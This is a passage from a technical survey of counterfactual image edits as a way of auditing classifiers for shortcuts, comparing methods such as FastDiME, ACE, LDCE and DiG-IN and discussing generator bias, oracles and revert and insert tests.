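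In the earlier example with the distance penalty, 73% of the edits had grey hair when the classifier used both wrinkles and hair. Running the wrinkles-only classifier as well gives a baseline of 17%.

The comparison is strongest when researchers know what each classifier relies on. They can arrange this by planting or removing a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being part of what the label means. For example, they can plant one by stamping a mark on most images of one class, or remove one by selecting photographs so that a natural correlation disappears.

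Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser (2020) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Plausible Counterfactuals*, using a classifier that labels faces as male or female. Their edits tended to turn men's hair blond, so they removed all blonde women from the training data and retrained the classifier. Some edits of a man's photograph still made his hair blond, but the predicted probability of "male" now also fell sharply in edits that left his hair dark. The evidence is only a handful of images, but it suggests that edits can keep making a side change after it is no longer needed to change the classifier's prediction.

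### Ordinary and group-robust training

*Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Kumar, Fathi and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a classifier on chest X-rays. In one dataset, medical devices such as pacemakers were visible in the X-rays of 91% of the patients with pleural effusion and 9% of the healthy ones. A classifier that relied only on devices would label 91% of these images correctly.

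Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimizes the average error over all images, so it rewards this shortcut. *Group-DRO* (group distributionally robust optimization) divides the images into groups, here by disease and device, and minimizes the error of the group with the highest error. A classifier that relied only on devices would misclassify every healthy patient with a device and every ill patient without one, so Group-DRO penalizes it heavily.

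For a second dataset, the researchers planted a shortcut by drawing a black dot in the centre of most of the pneumonia X-rays and few of the healthy ones. To measure whether an edit had changed the dot or device, they trained a separate detector d and defined the *Spurious Correlation Latching Score*:

SCLS = |d(x) − d(x′)|

The score is 0 if the edit doesn't change the detector's output, and 1 if the edit changes the output from certainty that the shortcut is present to certainty that it is absent, or the reverse.

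| Average over the edits | Dot, ERM | Dot, Group-DRO | Device, ERM | Device, Group-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLS | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Change in the target classifier's output | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Structural similarity to the original | 98.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.4 |
| Pixel distance from the original | 7.68 | 7.86 | 4.93 | 5.68 |

Only the SCLS clearly distinguishes the two kinds of classifier. The standard metrics, in the last three rows, are similar for both. An edit that erases a pacemaker stays close to the original image and changes the ERM classifier's answer, so it scores as well on these metrics as an edit that changes the lungs.

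The generator was a Cycle-GAN, not a diffusion model. It had two editing networks, one to make ill patients look healthy and one to do the opposite. Kumar and colleagues trained both under the supervision of the classifier they wanted to explain, so each classifier had its own generator. The training also rewarded "healthy" edits for resembling real healthy X-rays, most of which contain no device. This favours removing devices whichever classifier supervises the generator, and could explain part of the remaining 0.12 and 0.22.

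The Group-DRO classifiers may also still rely on the shortcut a little. Detector errors are a third possibility. The SCLS takes absolute values, so random errors add up instead of cancelling. The detector recognized the dots perfectly, but its AUC for devices was only 0.82.

### Counterfactual alignment

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) uses a fixed generator, VQ-GAN, which is an autoencoder trained independently of the classifiers. The method encodes a photograph as a latent vector z, subtracts a multiple of the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to z, and decodes the result. It increases the multiple until the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise.

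They then run a second classifier on the edited image to see whether its output has changed too. If f_b is the classifier that guided the edit and f_1 the second one, the *relative change* is

(f_1(x′) − f_1(x_0)) / (f_b(x′) − f_b(x_0))

Here x_0 is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the original, so the formula leaves out flaws that the autoencoder introduces even without an edit. A value of 1 means both outputs fell by the same amount, and 0 means the second output did not change.

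One test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. The second classifier recognized water backgrounds. The table gives averages over 4,097 test images, together with each bird classifier's AUC on images chosen to go against the correlation. Just Train Twice, another method meant to remove shortcuts, retrains with more weight on the images that the classifier first got wrong.

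| Training of the bird classifier | Relative change in the water classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Group-DRO | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.42 | 0.65 |

The edits rank the three classifiers in the same order as the AUC, which doesn't depend on the generator. This is good evidence that the differences in relative change reflect the classifiers.

The remaining 0.25 is harder to interpret. The Group-DRO classifier may still use the background. But Cohen and colleagues trained the water classifier on Waterbirds images too, so it may recognize water partly by the birds. Its output could then fall when only the bird has changed. They also found that the autoencoder, trained on a very broad collection of photographs, had difficulty altering features of the birds.

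In another test, they built the shortcut directly into a smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrows classifier to its output. On their example face, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97.

Since the formula for this classifier is known, we can compare the edit with how much the classifier actually relies on each feature. For each unit that the combined output fell, the eyebrow output fell by 0.97. Its weight is 0.3, so it accounts for 0.29 of the drop, and the smile output must have supplied the other 0.71. The eyebrow output therefore changed more than the smile output, although its weight was less than a third as large. An edit can exaggerate how much the classifier relies on a minor feature if a small step in z changes that feature a lot.

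### Scoring the same diffusion edits with different classifiers

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) introduced FastDiME. At each step, it replaces DiME's full denoising run with a single-pass estimate of the clean image, and it limits the edit to an automatically selected region.

The test for shortcuts used a separate classifier to guide FastDiME in adding or removing a suspected shortcut. Three classifiers then received the same edited images, so any changes besides the shortcut were also the same for all three. They had been trained on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% (fully balanced) of the positive cases had the shortcut. The table gives the average absolute change in their confidence.

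| Label and shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grows with the correlation in every row, as expected if the classifiers have learned the shortcuts. But it is not zero for the balanced classifiers, even though learning the shortcuts would have helped them little in training.

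The signed averages for the face data help explain why. The 100% classifier's confidence fell by 0.36 when an edit removed a smile and rose by 0.27 when an edit added one. The balanced classifier's confidence fell in both cases, by 0.09 when an edit removed a smile and by 0.04 when an edit added one, which a simple preference for smiling or serious faces can't explain.

We can separate the two influences approximately. Half the difference between the directions estimates the effect of the smile, and their average estimates the effect of being edited at all. The effect of the smile is about 0.32 for the 100% classifier and 0.03 for the balanced one. The effect of being edited is similar for both, at 0.05 and 0.07. So the balanced classifier probably makes little use of smiles, and much of its 0.14 probably comes from something else in the edited images. These estimates are approximate because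 the faces that lost a smile and those that gained one belong to different people.

Weng and colleagues warn that a generator may change signs of the disease along with the shortcut, because it has learned that the two occur together. To reduce this risk, they trained the guiding classifiers for the medical datasets only on patients with the disease. Using the same edited images for every classifier doesn't fully solve the problem, since a classifier that relies more on heart size will react more strongly if a pacemaker edit also changes the heart.

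### Changing the classifier that guides a diffusion model

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) guided Stable Diffusion with four leading ImageNet classifiers in turn. The conditions for comparing them were close to ideal, because the settings were the same for every classifier and the denoising added no fresh noise. The paper reports that the choice of classifier could strongly affect the edited image, but it gives examples and no counts. The four networks also differ in architecture and training data, so we can't trace a difference between two edits to a particular feature.

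The edits may also share changes that none of the classifiers caused. DiG-IN starts from a text prompt in which the target class name replaces the original class name, so Stable Diffusion can add what it associates with the new name before the classifier has any influence.

The same paper uses a more direct way of comparing two classifiers f and g. It searches for an image that maximizes

p_f(y|x) − p_g(y|x)

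A feature that raises both classifiers' probabilities equally doesn't change the difference between them. In one comparison of an adversarially robust classifier with a standard one, images that only the robust classifier recognized had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces but kept the shape of the object. Searching for images that only the standard classifier recognized produced richer textures and altered shapes.

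Another comparison involved CLIP, which classifies an image by how well it matches the text of each class name. The search found that CLIP labelled plain waffles "waffle iron" and stone bridges "steel arch bridge". The researchers then found the same errors on real photographs of the same kinds, so the errors are not artefacts of Stable Diffusion. In ImageNet's validation images, CLIP labelled 14% of viaducts "steel arch bridge".

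In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) used diffusion edits on a classifier with a planted shortcut, before and after correcting it. They added copyright tags to CelebA photographs and made the tags' opacity correlate with smiling. The classifier trained on these images averaged only 51.3% accuracy across the four combinations of smile and tag.

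To correct it, they edited its training images and had a "teacher", a person or another model, check whether each edit had changed the smile. They added the edits that had changed only the tag to the training data, with their original labels, and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy rose to 79.6%. In the examples shown, edits guided by the original classifier changed the tag, while those guided by the corrected one changed the facial expression. Similarly, edits guided by a hair-colour classifier changed make-up before correction and hair afterwards.

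The examples are striking, but there are no counts of how often the pattern occurs. The corrected classifier was also trained on the edits that used to change its answer, so it may have learned to ignore quirks of the editing method as well as the tag. A classifier corrected with ordinary photographs would be a cleaner comparison.

### Planted correlations and real ones

Jeanneret and colleagues object that tests with planted shortcuts are "quite extreme". In the test they criticize, every man in the training data smiles and no woman does. Real datasets have many correlated attributes, most only partly correlated. A method that reveals a total correlation may miss weaker correlations.

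The results for FastDiME support this objection. When the share of enlarged hearts with a pacemaker falls from 100% to 75%, the average change in confidence drops from 0.36 to 0.15, close to the balanced classifier's 0.12. A partial correlation can therefore be hard to distinguish from the background level, even with thousands of images. Later studies use partial correlations, such as those involving devices in Kumar and colleagues' X-rays. But they usually introduce or strengthen one shortcut at a time, so they don't test classifiers that rely slightly on each of several correlated features.

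### What the comparison leaves open

Suppose that edits guided by two age classifiers both add glasses along with wrinkles. The generator may have added the glasses because of the wrinkles, or both classifiers may use glasses to judge age. Classifiers trained on CelebA can easily rely on the same features. This is more likely when they share layers, as do the face classifiers used by Cohen and colleagues, which differ only in the weights of the last layer. Subtracting one set of edits from the other would remove the glasses whichever explanation is right.

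When the edits do differ, the size of the difference also depends on the generator. Suppose one classifier gives a wrinkled face a 0.95 probability of being old whatever its hair colour, and another gives 0.95 with grey hair and 0.90 with brown. At s = 10, this small reliance on hair multiplies the odds of grey hair by (0.95/0.90)^10, or about 1.7. If half of the generator's wrinkled faces have grey hair, the share of edits with grey hair rises from 50% to 63%. If only 1% do, the share rises to 1.7%. A search for the single best image could go from never adding grey hair to always adding it.

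The comparison can also hide a classifier's reliance on a feature, because the edit may have to add more wrinkles for one classifier than for the other. In the Gaussian example without a distance penalty, suppose each edit stops when the classifier's score has risen by 2. With a gradient of (1, 0), the edit adds 2 units of wrinkles and 1.2 units of grey hair. With a gradient of (1, 0.3), it adds 1.63 units of wrinkles and 1.24 units of grey hair. The two edits add almost the same amount of grey hair, although only the second classifier uses it.

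The ratio of grey hair to wrinkles shows the reliance, at 0.6 for the first classifier and 0.76 for the second. Comparing the edits at equal guidance strength would also show it, since they add 0.6 and 0.9 units of grey hair for each unit of s. Methods like DiME don't keep the strength equal, because they raise the guidance until an edit succeeds.

Finding no difference between two classifiers' edits also does not show that the classifiers rely on the same features. Bender, Delzer and colleagues repeated their correction with other editing methods, using pictures of squares in which the background was the shortcut. The classifier had the same shortcut each time, but DiME's edits did not help correct it. Accuracy stayed at 51.1% with DiME, while it rose to 88.1% with FastDiME and 94.5% with their own method.

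Retraining can change more than the classifier's use of the planted shortcut. A classifier trained with Group-DRO may rely less on devices but also respond differently to the lungs. Training several classifiers with each method would show how much the edits vary when the training data and method are the same. Group-DRO also requires labels for the suspected shortcut, which, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, are rarely available in practice. An auditor has to suspect a shortcut, such as glasses, before they can train a control classifier to ignore it.

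### Adding a second generator

A two-by-two design would also measure the generator's influence. It requires a second generator with the same architecture, trained on photographs selected so that grey hair is equally common among young and old people. Each generator edits the same faces with each classifier. The numbers below are invented and give the share of age edits that change the hair.

| | Generator trained on skewed data | Generator trained on balanced data |
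|---|---|---|
| Classifier with the hair shortcut | 70% | 45% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 40% | 10% |

Replacing the balanced classifier with the shortcut classifier adds 30 percentage points with the skewed generator and 35 with the balanced one, for an average classifier effect of 32.5 points. Replacing the balanced generator with the skewed one adds 25 points with the shortcut classifier and 30 with the balanced one, for an average generator effect of 27.5 points. Someone who ran only the usual combination would see hair change in 70% of edits and might attribute all of those changes to the classifier.

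The *interaction* measures whether the classifier effect depends on the generator. Here it is 30 − 35 = −5 points, which is small compared with the other two effects, but that comparison depends on measuring in percentage points. In the three-factor formula, the classifier and the prior multiply the odds, so the first cell would be 83%, given the other three, instead of 70%. A study should therefore report all four percentages, not just the averages.

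The remaining 10% comes from neither the planted shortcut nor the correlation between hair and age. It could come from random changes by the generator, errors by the oracle, or other correlations that both generators have learned. For example, balancing hair against age doesn't remove a correlation between hair and glasses.

None of the studies above runs all four combinations, although another published study may have. Rodriguez, Caccia and colleagues came fairly close in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021), though their method, DiVE, doesn't use diffusion. They trained one smile classifier on faces where the men smiled and the women didn't, and another on unbiased data. They then used an oracle to count how often a smile edit also changed the person's apparent gender, and estimated how often to expect this from each classifier's measured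 bias. They compared DiVE with an older method, Progressive Exaggeration.

| Share of edits that changed gender | Biased classifier, adding a smile | Biased classifier, removing a smile | Unbiased classifier, adding a smile | Unbiased classifier, removing a smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE | 22% | 36% | 10% | 7% |
| Progressive Exaggeration | 12% | 35% | 7% | 8% |
| Expected from the classifier's bias | 75% | 67% | 4% | 0% |

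DiVE's generator was not trained on the biased data, so the difference between its edits for the two classifiers is good evidence that the classifier influences them. But the difference is only 12 points for adding a smile and 29 for removing one, while the classifiers' measured biases differ by 71 and 67. With the unbiased classifier, DiVE changed gender slightly more often than expected, which could be due to the generator or to oracle errors.

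Progressive Exaggeration trains its generator on the same data as the classifier, so the biased classifier is paired with a biased generator and the unbiased classifier with an unbiased one. Comparing its figures with DiVE's can't isolate the generator's effect, because the two methods also differ in other ways. The missing test is an unbiased classifier paired with a generator trained on the biased faces, which would show how often the generator changes gender when the classifier relies little on gender.

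## How can one test whether the classifier uses a feature that the edit changed?

Testing one feature directly is often simpler than retraining a classifier. If an age edit adds wrinkles and grey hair, anyone who can run the classifier can test each change separately by making images that differ only in that change and comparing the classifier's outputs.

The classifier has to be tested directly because its training data doesn't reliably show which features it uses. Cohen and colleagues found that a classifier trained on correlated attributes doesn't necessarily use them together, and that a classifier can link attributes that are uncorrelated in the data.

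### Reverting and inserting changes

A *revert test* undoes one change in the finished edit. If the classifier goes back to its old answer, that change was necessary for the new answer, given the other changes. An *insert test* makes only that change to the original photograph. If the classifier then gives the new answer, the change was sufficient.

Suppose an edit towards "old" adds wrinkles, turns the hair grey and makes the face look more masculine. The table gives invented probabilities of "old" for all eight combinations of these changes.

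| Other changes | Hair unchanged | Hair turned grey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Masculine features | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Wrinkles | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Wrinkles and masculine features | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The full edit raises the classifier's probability of "old" from 0.10 to 0.92. Reverting only the hair lowers it to 0.82, which is still "old", and inserting only the grey hair raises it to 0.12, which is still "young". Reverting only the wrinkles lowers it to 0.12, and inserting only the wrinkles raises it to 0.80. So the wrinkles are necessary and sufficient for the new answer, and the grey hair is neither.

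Shapley values can divide the total rise of 0.82 among the three changes. Grey hair adds 0.02 in the three orders where it comes before the wrinkles and 0.10 in the three where it comes after them, so its share is the average, 0.06. The share for wrinkles is 0.75, and for masculine features it is 0.01. Grey hair is therefore nearly irrelevant to the classifier's answer, though it may well be the first change a viewer notices.

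### When features interact

Grey hair multiplies the odds of "old" by 2.25 on the wrinkled face but by only about 1.2 on the smooth one. Because the difference appears in the odds, it isn't just a result of probabilities being squeezed near 0 and 1. An auditor who ran only insert tests would underestimate the effect of hair.

The conclusion also depends on the threshold. If a system assigns the label "old" only when its probability is above 0.85, wrinkles alone are no longer enough, and reverting the hair undoes the flip. Recording the probabilities is therefore better than counting flips.

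Either test can miss a feature that the classifier uses if one counts only label flips. Suppose a classifier labels a face "old" when it has wrinkles or grey hair, and the edit adds both. Reverting either change leaves the label at "old", so only the insert tests show that the classifier uses these features. If the classifier requires both, only the revert tests show this. If it requires any two of wrinkles, grey hair and glasses, and the edit adds all three, neither test flips the label, because inserting one feature is not enough and reverting one leaves the other two. Testing every combination would solve this, but ten features have 1,024 combinations.

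*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* describes a blond-hair classifier trained on CelebA photographs in which gender predicted hair colour 98% of the time. The classifier learned to rely on both features. When an edit changed only one of them, the other still favoured the original class, and the classifier's answer flipped about half the time. If inserting a feature doesn't flip the answer, that is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores the feature.

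### Making an edit that changes one feature

Both tests need images in which only one feature has changed. If the head hasn't moved, one can sometimes copy just the hair from the edited photograph onto the original. One can't separate wrinkles from masculine features this way, because they occupy the same skin.

A generator can make such an edit, but it may again change correlated features along with the intended one. In the Gaussian example without a distance penalty, an edit that adds one unit of grey hair also adds 0.6 units of wrinkles. A classifier that uses only wrinkles would respond to this edit, and someone running the insert test would wrongly conclude that it uses hair. Someone therefore has to check the other features in the test image too, ideally with human ratings like those that Balakrishnan and colleagues collected.

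The editing process itself can also change the classifier's output, as it did for the balanced age classifier in the FastDiME experiments. To account for this, one can run the same process without guidance and subtract the change in output that it produces.

Some researchers avoid generators by copying pixels from other photographs. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) uses datasets such as COCO, in which annotators have marked the pixels that belong to each object. The method can remove an object, or insert one by copying its pixels from another image, and it avoids covering the object that the classifier is supposed to recognize. For *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), the researchers collected examples of a suspected shortcut from search engines and had people mark where to put it in photographs of other classes. They then checked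 whether the classifier assigned the edited photographs to the class linked to the shortcut.

These methods work much better for objects than for ageing skin. A pasted object can also look out of place, and the classifier may respond to its edges or to whatever it covers. Pasting an unrelated object of the same size in the same place would be a useful control.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* runs insert tests on a large scale. It moves an image's internal representation along one direction, meant to represent one feature, and uses a diffusion model to turn the result back into an image. It counts a *verified flip* only if the real classifier changes its answer and the intended feature has moved the right way in the new image.

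In one test, running the real classifier verified far fewer flips than a simple approximation of it had predicted. The classifier distinguished fireboats from lifeboats and had a planted shortcut, the water jet. The approximation predicted 444 flips for the water-jet direction, of which 92 were verified, and 309 for a direction automatically labeled "hertfordshire", of which 4 were verified.

A verified flip doesn't show that the other features stayed the same. For a classifier of freight cars and passenger cars, the method found a direction labelled "tracks". Edits along it often rearranged the whole scene, and many removed the car as well as adding a view down the rails. The classifier classified these images of empty tracks as freight cars, but either change could have caused the flip.

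### What an edit confined to one region shows

If an edit keeps part of a photograph fixed, any change in the classifier's output must come from the rest. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) begin with an edit that turns a jay into a bulbul, another bird. The edit changed the head, the feathers, the branch and the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change affected the classifier's output. Their method redraws only a chosen region, such as the head, and they argue that this allows causal conclusions about the classifier.

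If redrawing only one region of the photograph flips the classifier's answer, the region's new content was enough to flip it. This conclusion doesn't depend on an oracle or on what the generator has learned. But a region can contain several features. In the invented example, redrawing only the skin of the face could add both wrinkles and masculine features and raise the probability to 0.82, and the result wouldn't show how much of the rise came from each.

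The flip also doesn't show that the region was necessary or special. Sobieski and colleagues could change the classifier's prediction from cat to tiger by editing either the paws or the snout. When they used arbitrary masks covering 10% to 20% of the picture, they still flipped between 87.6% and 96.9% of the images, depending on the pair of classes. They reasonably present this as evidence of the method's versatility, but it also means that an auditor should expect most regions of that size to produce a flip. A flip from redrawing only the hair would be more informative if redrawing an equally large part of the background usually failed to change the prediction.

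One can also run a revert test on regions of the image. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie noticed that the generator could change a person's hairstyle during a smile edit. Their method, ACE, therefore ends by restoring the original photograph everywhere except around the largest changes. For smile edits, the flip rate was 99.97% without this restoration and 99.86% with it, while the average number of changed attributes fell from 3.43 to 2.94. For age edits, the flip rate fell from 99.77% to 99.35%. So the flips hardly ever depended on the changes that ACE undid. The comparison doesn't test side changes close to the mouth, because ACE keeps them.

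### Checks on real photographs

The same three researchers also tested two of their findings without a generator. They had found that a frown changed the age classifier's answer, so they photographed one person with and without a frown against the same scenery. Edits of smiles had suggested that the smile classifier used high cheekbones and red cheeks. The researchers found that it labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and that red make-up on the cheeks made it more confident.

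These photographs don't involve a diffusion model, so they are better evidence about the classifier than edits are. But there are very few of them. The frown test involved one person, and the paper gives no counts for cheekbones or make-up. It also doesn't compare frowning with other expressions. If the person was already close to the classifier's threshold, raising the eyebrows might also have changed the classification. Frowning also creases the forehead, so the classifier may have responded to the creases, as it would to wrinkles.

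A larger version would need only a few dozen people. Each could frown, raise their eyebrows and keep a neutral face, in random order, and the researchers could report the average change in the classifier's output for each expression. To test hair colour, the same people could wear a brown wig and a grey one.

An auditor can also use existing photographs, pairing each grey-haired face with a brown-haired one of the same age, gender, expression and lighting, and then comparing the classifier's outputs across many such pairs. The matching has to be close. CelebA's only age label records whether a person is young, and among the people who aren't, those with grey hair are probably older on average and have more wrinkles. Matching on that label alone would therefore attribute some of the effect of wrinkles to hair colour. Unlabelled features can cause the same error.

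The nearest published results to this don't match the images but do separate them by class and shortcut. On real photographs, the fireboat classifier was right 98.8% of the time when there was a water jet and 93.4% of the time when there wasn't, a gap that fits the planted shortcut. The freight car classifier is a more complicated case. Edits along the "tracks" direction produced 40 verified flips. But among real photographs with tracks, the classifier got only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars wrong. A classifier can respond to a feature and still seldom make a mistake because of it, since a real photograph of a passenger car usually contains plenty of other evidence. (Seventeen photographs are also too few to rule out an error rate of 20%.)

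Finding the feature in the training photographs is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on the editing method. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) changes pixels directly, without a generator. Its edits towards "granny smith", a kind of apple, added marks that looked like text, and the researchers suspected that the many watermarked stock photographs in that class were the cause. With no generator involved, the marks must have come from the classifier, which could have learned them from the watermarks. If a diffusion model had made the edits, the marks could have come from it instead, because it could have learned them from the same photographs.

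### Does the edit flip a second network?

The retrained surrogate mentioned earlier is a common check in work from 2025 and 2026. Bender and colleagues train it to reproduce the target classifier's answers, starting from different random weights. Their *non-adversarial rate* is

NA = (edits that flip both networks) / (edits that flip the target classifier)

With a smile classifier that had learned the copyright-tag shortcut, DiME flipped the answer in 88.5% of cases, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over to the surrogate. Bender and colleagues' own method flipped the answer in 94.0% of cases, and all of those flips carried over. The non-adversarial rate is therefore good for detecting edits that look successful only because they fool one network. But it needs to be read together with the flip rate, because on the pictures of squares, ACE had a non-adversarial rate of 100% while flipping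 only 3.4% of the images.

The rate misses side changes that neither network uses, and it can also favour edits that make side changes. The surrogate learns from photographs in which wrinkles and grey hair often occur together, so it may give hair some weight even if the target classifier gives it none. To change its prediction for a brown-haired face, it would then need deeper wrinkles than the target classifier does. An edit that adds just enough wrinkles to flip the target classifier would not flip the surrogate, so it would count as adversarial even though it is faithful. If the generator also turned the hair grey, the edit could flip both networks and count as a success.

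*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* acknowledges a further weakness, that a meaningless pattern can pass the test if it fools every network trained on the same data. Bender and colleagues' earlier method had a rate of 96.5% on the blond-hair classifier, but in a random sample of its edits it frequently painted masks and textures onto the faces. Training the second network on balanced data would make it more useful for detecting reliance, but the test would then compare differently trained classifiers, which has the difficulties described in the previous section.

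### Oracles that confuse features

Most of these tests require checking which features an image shows, and researchers usually use an oracle for this. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) proposes counting the edits that both the target classifier and an oracle assign to the target class, but warns that the result could reflect the oracle more than the classifier. Väth and colleagues used several networks trained on the same data as the target classifier, and called them a "cheap though not perfect proxy" for human judgement. Using several networks averages out their individual mistakes, but not mistakes they all share, such as predicting grey hair because a face is wrinkled.

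Suppose an oracle for grey hair detects 95% of real changes to grey but also reports one in 20% of the edits that only add wrinkles. If 10% of the age edits really turn the hair grey, the oracle will report

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.275

or 27.5%, nearly three times the true rate. The error affects the count of changed attributes and Correlation Difference, and a pacemaker detector that responds to signs of disease would distort Kumar and colleagues' shortcut score in the same way. It also affects insert tests. An auditor who adds only wrinkles to a face may throw away a perfectly good test image because the oracle reports that the hair has changed.

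If we know the oracle's two error rates, we can correct the figure:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarms) / (detection rate − false alarms)

Here the corrected rate is (0.275 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.10. The false-alarm rate has to be measured on faces with added wrinkles and unchanged hair. On ordinary photographs of young people, the same oracle might have a false-alarm rate of only 2%, which would give a corrected rate of 27%, almost the same as the uncorrected 27.5%.

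Measuring those errors requires images whose features we already know. For hair, we could photograph the same people with and without a grey wig. For features that are harder to stage, people could rate a sample of the edits. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* had 20 people judge edited faces, partly to check its oracle. But the edits came from only four photographs for each of the 40 attributes, far too few to estimate an error rate for any one attribute.

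One can also train the oracle on balanced data and check its accuracy on each combination of features separately. The oracles in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* were more than 90% accurate on every combination of class and shortcut. For CelebA, though, the oracle learned from the same labels as the editing method, which the researchers say favours their method in some comparisons.

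*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) rescored every edit with six independently trained evaluators. The researchers set a separate threshold for each evaluator to balance its missed cases against its false alarms, because with a fixed threshold of 0.5 the results would have reflected the evaluators' calibration as well as the quality of the edits. The evaluators' AUCs for detecting pleural effusion ranged from 0.756 to 0.864, but all six ranked the editing methods in almost the same order (average rank correlation 0.949). This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one evaluator. It is weaker evidence about side changes, because evaluators can confuse the same two features and still agree on which method is best.

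Calibration doesn't help with a feature that has no oracle. Goldwasser and Hooker describe an edit for a gender classifier that cut a person's hair short. Their attribute scores didn't show the change, because CelebA has no label for hair length. In other gender edits, the scores pointed to wavy hair, which Goldwasser and Hooker consider the nearest available proxy for length. An auditor who read only the scores would have tested whether the classifier uses wavy hair, and might never have tested hair length.

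## Which choices of method raise or lower the generator's share?

The generator determines much more of the edit in some methods than in others. DVCE uses an unconditional generator, which receives no information about the target class. Many later methods have dropped this precaution and use large text-to-image generators, because these are available ready-made and produce better pictures.

### Giving the generator the target class

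A generator that receives the label "zebra" in effect contains a second classifier. The difference between its noise estimates with and without the label points towards whatever it has learned to associate with zebras. If a method uses this difference at weight w while also following the target classifier, the three-factor formula gets a fourth factor:

q(x′) ∝ p(x′) · p_G(y|x′)^w · p(y|x′)^s · exp(−d(x, x′))

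p_G(y|x′) is the probability of the class according to the generator. Suppose the target classifier uses only stripes, while p_G for a striped animal is 0.99 on grassland and 0.90 elsewhere. At a guidance scale of w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the label multiplies the odds of grassland by (0.99/0.90)^7.5, or about 2. This is in addition to any grass the prior already adds to pictures of striped animals. An unguided control can show the label's effect if it keeps the label and removes only the target classifier.

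### LDCE's filter

LDCE, the method in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, uses a class label or a prompt such as "a photo of a smiling person" more cautiously. It denoises with the estimate made without the label or prompt, so neither pushes the image by itself. At each location in the compressed image, LDCE measures the angle between the classifier's push and the generator's direction for the class. It keeps the classifier's push where the angle is below a threshold and sets it to zero elsewhere. With text prompts, the threshold was 50 degrees for ImageNet and 90 degrees for faces.

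The researchers contrast LDCE's filter with DVCE, whose robust helper classifier adds a direction of its own. In 97.73% of the cases they measured, the helper's gradient was more than 60 degrees from the target classifier's, well outside DVCE's 30-degree cone. LDCE's filter can only remove parts of the target classifier's gradient, so they argue that it can suppress features but not add any.

That is true of each location separately, but choosing which locations to keep also gives the whole push a direction. Stable Diffusion describes each location with four numbers. Two unrelated directions in four dimensions are within 50 degrees of each other about 12% of the time, so the filter would keep about 12% of a random classifier's push. Everything it keeps points roughly towards the generator's version of the class. If the pushes are equally long at every location, a filtered step of length 1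 moves the image about 0.27 units in that direction. Without the filter, the average would be zero. (For comparison, DVCE's helper contributes about 0.5 units.)

Removing most of the classifier's push doesn't weaken the guidance, because the algorithm in the earlier version of the LDCE paper rescales what is left to a fixed strength. An LDCE edit guided by a random classifier might therefore still look a little like a leopard, which would be worth testing.

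The filter made the edits more realistic but less likely to flip the classifier's decision. With a class-conditional generator, it improved FID, a standard realism score where lower is better, from 21.7 to 14.0, while the flip rate fell from 98.4% to 83.1%. With text prompts, FID went from 38.0 to 21.0 and the flip rate from 98.5% to 84.4%. The filter probably removed some adversarial noise, as the researchers intended, but it may also have removed evidence of the classifier's real reliance on a feature that the generator doesn't associate with the class.

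The smile classifier had learned to use copyright tags, which Stable Diffusion probably doesn't associate with smiling people, so the filter would keep the classifier's push on the tag only where the directions happened to agree. The researchers acknowledge that the filter can suppress the classifier's signal, and recommend making several edits with different noise, because a feature missing from one may appear in another. This helps with features the filter removes by chance, but much less with a shortcut that the generator never associates with the class.

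LDCE's age edits often added or removed glasses, and the researchers tested the classifier's response to glasses separately. They used another editor, InstructPix2Pix, to add glasses to 50 young people and remove them from 50 old ones. Adding glasses shifted the age classifier's output by 7.6% towards "old", and removing them shifted it 8.7% towards "young". This is decent evidence that the classifier uses glasses a little, although InstructPix2Pix may also have changed the skin around the eyes.

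They also checked some findings on real photographs. A classifier had mistaken a young bald eagle for a kite, and an edit towards "bald eagle" gave the bird a white head. The generator could have added this because it has presumably learned what adult bald eagles look like. But the classifier also got 88% wrong of 50 photographs of young bald eagles that the researchers collected from the internet. Comparing this with its error rate on adults would show how much of the problem comes from the missing white head.

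### Editing without any classifier

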